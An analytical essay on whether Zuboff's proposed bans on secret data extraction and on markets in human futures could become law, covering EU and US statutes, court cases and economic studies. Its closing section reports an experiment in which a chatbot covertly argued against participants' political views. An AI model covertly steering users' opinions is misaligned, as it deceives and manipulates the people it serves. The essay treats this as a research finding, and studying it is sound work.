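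That seems the sensible interpretation, and it means she shouldn't have said there was no point. It also gives her a way to rank laws, since rules that reveal or reduce extraction are worth having. She praises British rules that require services to collect less data from children, but dismisses content moderation as "quicksand". That is slightly inconsistent with her praise of the DSA, much of which governs how platforms handle illegal posts.

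European law also mixes regulation with abolition more than her slogan suggests. In the Angwin interview, Zuboff was angry that Amazon claimed its face-recognition software could detect fear. "You have no right to my face," she said, and still less to her fear. The EU's AI Act mostly regulates, but since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. It has also banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras.

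### Europe since 2025

If regulation is a step towards Zuboff's bans, the next law should be stronger, but Europe has been moving the other way. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission promoted it as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029.

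Two of the proposed changes directly affect secret extraction. One would narrow the definition of personal data, so the GDPR might not cover information held by a company that couldn't itself identify the person. The other would let companies train AI on personal data as a legitimate interest, without asking first, though people could object. A third change might help Zuboff's cause by having browsers automatically send websites a person's choice about tracking, so that people could refuse once instead of answering hundreds of banners. Under the proposal, however, news publishers could ignore the signal.

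The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification. They dropped the narrower definition. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they would keep the GDPR's existing one while making AI training easier. On the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) criticises the result in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* as protecting trade secrets while weakening data protection.

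None of this is law yet, because the member states still have to reach agreement with the European Parliament. A split in Parliament's largest group, the centre-right EPP, has interrupted the work there, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv. If the AI provision passes, it will legalise some of what Zuboff calls theft. At Harvard in 2024, she described training AI on copyrighted books, music and voices as stealing and said that "stealing is a crime".

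Europe also faces pressure from Washington. In August 2025, Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In her El País interview that December, Zuboff urged EU leaders to be "fierce" in response. By July 2026 she sounded disappointed. She recalled that in 2019, when Europe alone looked able to stop a slide into "digital dystopia", Ursula von der Leyen "seemed to grasp her historical moment". Von der Leyen's Commission later proposed the omnibus.

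### The United States

In the 2022 paper, Zuboff lists several American initiatives as signs that abolition was getting closer. She calls bills to ban surveillance advertising and political microtargeting "significant", and data protection and antitrust bills "historic". She says only that a Federal Trade Commission consultation on commercial surveillance "may augur a watershed". She welcomes the initiatives as a group but doesn't identify any of them as the law she wants.

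They differ a lot in how close they come to her bans:

- The Banning Surveillance Advertising Act of 2022 came closest. It would have stopped advertising companies from targeting people with their personal data, while allowing advertisements matched to the page or to a broad area such as a city. The news site could have put shoes beside an article about a marathon, but couldn't have used its readers' histories.
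- The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have limited what companies could collect in the first place.
- The Competition and Antitrust Law Enforcement Reform Act of 2021 would have made large mergers easier to block, which might have helped with a deal like Fitbit but wouldn't have touched extraction.

Congress passed none of the three bills. The privacy bill got furthest, clearing a House committee by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached a full House vote. All three lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. The Federal Trade Commission's consultation hadn't produced even a proposed rule when its chair, Lina Khan, left in January 2025. The day before Zuboff and Vestager spoke at Harvard, the agency published a study documenting "vast surveillance" of social media users.

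Other laws now ban the sale of certain data outright. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has prohibited the sale of bulk sensitive data about Americans, including their health records and precise locations, to buyers linked to China, Russia and four other countries. The rule is meant to protect national security, and brokers may still sell the same data to American advertisers. Oregon went further in 2026 by banning the sale of anyone's precise location.

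Maryland's law, in effect since October 2025, is the most ambitious. It bans the sale of sensitive data, even with consent, and bans targeted advertising to people under 18. It also limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for a product or service the consumer has requested, and someone who asks to read the news hasn't requested a record of their searches. The GDPR has a similar rule, but it lets the company state the purpose itself.

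That comes close to a ban on behavioural surplus. But the same law lets companies target advertisements at adults who haven't opted out, which suggests legislators expected some of the surplus to remain. How much remains will depend on how strictly the state's attorney general and courts interpret "necessary".

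## Could the two bans be written as law, and what would they change?

A court could probably enforce a ban on secret data extraction if lawmakers did not rely on the word "secret". A ban on markets in human futures is much harder to write, because Zuboff's descriptions of these markets fit credit scoring and most insurance as well as personalised advertising.

### What makes extraction secret?

Hidden tracking would be the easy case under a statute that simply banned companies from taking data about people in secret. Users of the pulse app that sent heart rates to Facebook didn't know about the transfer and couldn't refuse it, so the practice would be illegal under any definition of "secret."

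It is harder to decide whether data collection is secret when it is disclosed in a consent notice that nobody reads. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The biggest lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause. A ban that defined "secret" as undisclosed would not cover this network, while one that defined it as unknown to the user would put almost every website in breach.

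A judge might instead ask what a reasonable user would expect. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) points out the problem with such tests, which is that people get used to being watched. Each doorbell camera or smartwatch that the law ignores makes the next one seem normal, so a ban based on expectations would weaken over time. Facebook has already tried to benefit from this. Zuboff recounts that in 2019 its lawyers told a California court that sharing personal information on the network negates any reasonable expectation of privacy.

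A statute would also have to treat secret inference as a kind of taking, or companies could collect harmless data openly and deduce the rest. Someone can knowingly post a photo without knowing what a company will use a model to infer from it. Zuboff's chapter *Caveat Usor* describes an "abyss between what people can know and what can be known about them". She also quotes a 2003 Google patent application about deducing facts that users had left out on purpose "because of privacy considerations".

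Rob Lucas, reviewing Zuboff's work in New Left Review, doubts that data can be stolen, since the person still has whatever the company copied. He also sees no line between useful data and behavioural surplus, because the same click can improve a search engine and target an advertisement. The first objection is mostly about vocabulary. Wiretapping is a crime even though its victims keep everything they had. The second objection is right, but Lucas also suggests a way round it when he says that the real difference is between uses of data. A statute could list the permitted uses and forbid the rest, whatever the user clicked. Maryland's limit on collection works roughly like this, and a court does not have to establish what anybody knew.

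### The AI agent

A woman might connect her email and bank accounts to a personal AI agent so that it can pay her bills and book her travel. She knows what data she is handing over, and the agent would be useless without it. A ban on secret extraction alone would therefore allow this, even though the agent's company may learn far more about her than Facebook learned from the pulse app.

But nobody asked her brother whether the company could read what he wrote to her about his divorce. A very strict ban would protect him, but it would also outlaw the agent and probably spam filters. Cases like his support the argument in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that democratic institutions should govern data rather than leave it to individual rights.

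The broad ban that Krell heard in Berlin would cover the agent, because it applied to turning experience into information at all, but it would also cover a diary app. In the 2022 paper, Zuboff gives people authority over whether to disclose something, to whom, how much and "for what purpose". By that standard, the woman is exercising her right when she connects her bank account. The company violates that right only if it uses her records for something else, such as predicting when she will be desperate enough to accept an expensive loan. Zuboff's wider objection to taking human experience therefore applies to the reuse of her data, and it should probably stop there.

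Unlike an advertisement, an agent can also make the purchase. A hotel that pays to be the agent's choice has bought something very close to the "guarantee" Zuboff worries about. But travel agents have long taken commissions from hotels, and whether this payment would be illegal depends on the second ban.

### Where does a market in human futures begin?

Zuboff has described markets in human futures in two ways. According to Hackett, she spoke in Paris of products designed to "coax, tune, and herd our behavior". Her 2022 paper includes buyers interested in "knowing, reinforcing, or inhibiting" what people will do. Only the second description covers a lender who just wants to know whether you'll repay.

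That suggests two possible definitions:

- **Narrow:** no business may charge others for the chance to influence people whom it has selected using predictions from their personal data.
- **Broad:** no business may pay for, or set a price by, a prediction of what people will do.

| Practice | Narrow ban | Broad ban |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised advertising | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Advertising matched only to page content | Lawful | Unlawful if expected clicks affect the price |
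| Credit scoring | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Insurance pricing | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Fraud detection | Lawful | Probably unlawful |

A site can place a shoe advertisement beside an article about a marathon without knowing anything about the reader. But the placement relies on a guess that people who read about marathons click on shoe advertisements, and that guess probably comes from how earlier readers behaved. The broad ban could therefore cover most online advertising priced by results.

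A credit score is a much purer example of a prediction for sale than anything in advertising, because the lender pays for an estimate of how likely the borrower is to default. The trade is also older than Google. According to New Left Review, the American company TRW gathered data on tens of millions of consumers in the 1970s to sell to potential creditors. American law has regulated credit files since 1970, and people can see their files and dispute mistakes. Few of them would be better off if lenders went back to judging applicants by traits such as accent.

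Insurance puts a price on future events, so the broad ban would destroy most of it. Zuboff has reason to worry about insurers. In *The Secrets of Surveillance Capitalism*, she quotes a car insurance consultant who divides monitored Americans into people with court-ordered ankle trackers and "everyone else". But a legislature could restrict trackers in cars without banning actuarial pricing.

Fraud detection would need an exemption from both the broad ban and the ban on secret extraction. A bank's software estimates whether the person making a payment is a thief, and it works partly because thieves don't know what it looks for.

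The narrow ban is the only version of the second ban that a legislature could sensibly pass, and it resembles the American bill against surveillance advertising that lapsed in 2023. Its main weakness is that it applies only to companies that charge others for the use of predictions. Amazon could still use predictions to sell its own products, while a newspaper would lose its personalised advertisements. Zuboff told The Intercept that companies would rather keep their raw data and sell the value they add. A narrow ban would give them a reason to keep the predictions too, and perhaps to buy the businesses, such as shoe shops, that would otherwise have paid for them.

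Brennan-Marquez and Susser, in *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets*, describe a gap in Zuboff's second ban, the one on markets in human futures. They borrow a thought experiment from the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, in which a planning machine analyzes someone's phone, viewing habits and searches, infers that a Prius would suit them and sends one to their door. The ban doesn't apply because nobody has sold a prediction.

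Their larger complaint is that Zuboff only wants to restore an older market capitalism, when computers might make it possible to protect freedom without markets. They grant that restoration could be the right strategy, which partly answers this complaint. Their alternative also has an unsolved problem, because planners would need to learn what people want without either prices or extreme surveillance. The most promising proposal they discuss is a public catalogue in which people list their needs, but it still relies on discounts to keep the lists accurate. Anyone who hopes to solve that problem should still want the first ban, because surveillance is the easy way to run a planned economy.

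### Slavery, organs and child labour

Slavery, organ sales and child labour, which Zuboff uses as comparisons, are all profitable trades that governments have restricted. Most countries also reject consent as a defence for slavery and organ sales, so a person cannot legally sell a kidney even if they want to. This supports Zuboff's case by showing that clicking "accept" needn't settle whether a trade is legal.

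But the cases differ a lot in what people lose. A slave loses everything and an organ seller loses a kidney, while the runner whose searches a website copied may notice only more shoe advertisements. Organ law bans sales but permits gifts, so it is a fair model for banning markets in human futures but a poor one for banning secret data extraction. Child labour laws protect people who are too young to choose, so they support the existing European and Maryland bans on targeting children better than they support a ban for adults.

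Zuboff's own theory offers a precedent that fits her proposal less well. In an interview with Nesta, a British innovation foundation, she traces her account of capitalism to the historian Karl Polanyi, who described how markets turned human life into "labour" and nature into "land". Democracies regulated the markets in both through laws on wages, hours and planning, but did not abolish them.

The comparisons can't show that this market deserves a ban. Less dramatic precedents fit it better, and none of those laws required anyone to show that the practice was like slavery. In 1988 the United States stopped most private employers from using lie detectors, and in 2008 it barred health insurers from setting premiums by genetic information. France went further in 2019 and made it a crime to use data about named judges to predict their decisions. Congress also abolished the futures market in onions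 in 1958.

### Is a ban too blunt?

The Spanish legal scholar Álvarez Rodríguez, in *Democracia constitucional y capitalismo de vigilancia*, argues that prohibition fits badly with constitutional government, which exists to protect liberty. Spain's constitution recognises freedom of enterprise, so companies may offer their services and consumers may accept or refuse them. Álvarez Rodríguez also argues that a ban should not be the first and only response, and that it would create a black market.

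The argument from liberty is much stronger against the ban on markets in human futures than against the ban on secret data extraction, because consumers can't accept or refuse extraction they don't know about. Álvarez Rodríguez also mentions the view that these technologies alter people's preferences, which would make each use of them a little less free. Ordinary advertisers, such as shoe shops, are unlikely to buy predictions on a black market. Criminals and foreign data brokers still might, but the trade would lose most of its revenue if ordinary advertisers left.

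*Economies of Surveillance*, a 2020 review in the Harvard Law Review by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq, is more sympathetic to Zuboff and probably more damaging. It praises her account of the harms but finds the problem "less amenable to facile legal intervention than she implies". Cuéllar and Huq think she says too little about the benefits of the new tools, and they worry that a state with extensive control over surveillance capitalism could itself threaten liberty and democracy.

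A ban on secret extraction would still let a map use your location to give directions, which is the best answer to the concern about lost benefits. On state power, Zuboff can reply that governments already use data collected by private companies. She cites research on American agencies that buy location data and so avoid constitutional limits on searches, a practice its critics call "data laundering". Ending that supply would weaken the state in that respect. But inspectors enforcing the ban would have a lot of power if they could look inside every company's models, and Zuboff needs a plan for limiting that power, which the bans don't include.

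### The free-speech obstacle

American lawmakers face a further difficulty in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court case. Pharmacies were selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and pharmaceutical companies used them to tailor sales pitches. Vermont barred the sale of these records for marketing, and barred drug companies from using them that way, unless the doctor consented. The court struck the law down six to three. It held that Vermont had restricted speech based on its content and speaker, since researchers could still get the same records.

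This is a problem for Zuboff's second ban. The narrow version singles out people who want to persuade, much as Vermont's law did, while the broad version discriminates less but would close the credit bureaus. The court suggested that a more coherent privacy law, allowing disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances, would have presented quite a different case. A general rule with few exceptions might therefore survive a challenge that would defeat a rule aimed at marketers.

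The first ban looks safer from a free-speech challenge, because it restricts how companies get data more than what they say with it. When Clearview AI was sued in Illinois for making faceprints from online photos without consent, it argued that the state's biometric privacy law violated its freedom of speech. In 2021 a judge refused to dismiss the suit.

Zuboff argues that American officials in the 1990s conflated freedom of internet commerce with freedom of speech. She may be right, but Congress can't overrule the Supreme Court on the First Amendment with an ordinary statute, a limit European legislators don't face.

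### What would advertisers and free services lose?

The best evidence on advertisers comes from *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, by Wernerfelt and colleagues, which reports a randomised experiment covering more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta normally uses purchase data from shops' own websites to find likely buyers. For a small share of users, it instead aimed the same campaigns at people likely to click, whom it can identify with data from its own services. The median cost of winning one extra customer rose 31%, from about $38 to about $50, and small advertisers suffered most. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, but the study's design is strong.

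Apple provided a test on a larger scale in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Aridor and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* that click-through rates fell by 37% on the Meta advertisements that relied most on the lost data. Online shops that depended heavily on Meta lost revenue compared with those that didn't.

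These are serious costs, especially for small shops, but a ban would probably cost the economy less than they suggest. Lucas points out that shoppers have limited incomes. If a runner has $100 to spend, the shoe shop and the garden centre can't both be certain of getting it. Some of what one business gains from better targeting is lost by another, and a ban would take that targeting away from both.

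For free services, the estimates are much further apart. Google (2019) switched off third-party cookies, which let outside companies follow people between websites, for a random group of users. Average revenue at 500 large publishers fell by 52%. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, studied millions of ad sales at one American media company and found that a cookie raised revenue by about 4%.

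Neither figure predicts the effect of a ban. Google's experiment probably overstates the loss, because advertisers could move their money to users who still had cookies. The other study covers a single company and had no random assignment. Meta expected Apple's change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Facebook stayed free, and by 2023 Meta's revenue had reached a record. A complete ban would go further than Apple did, but it seems more likely to reduce the revenue of free services than to end them.

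### How far does covert influence change people?

Zuboff's case for the second ban depends partly on companies being able to shape behaviour, and the evidence for that is weaker than her language suggests. One of her main examples is Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment, in which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) secretly altered the feeds of 689,003 users. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. It was wrong to do this without asking them, but the effect was small.

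Advertising can do more than that, but it is still far from guaranteeing a sale. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz and colleagues, 2017) reports up to about 50% more purchases when beauty advertisements matched people's personalities than when they were mismatched. The campaign reached 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases. The comparison is uncertain because Facebook's software chose who saw each advertisement within the target groups.

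The most recent test, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), used a chatbot instead of advertising. In this experiment with 3,160 people, the chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point.

This does not prove that covert influence is harmless. The chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, a company could try many more messages, and a single point can decide a close election. Shoe purchases are also easier to influence than political opinions. But in the same study, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21 points, and a ban on secret extraction would not stop a chatbot from arguing openly.
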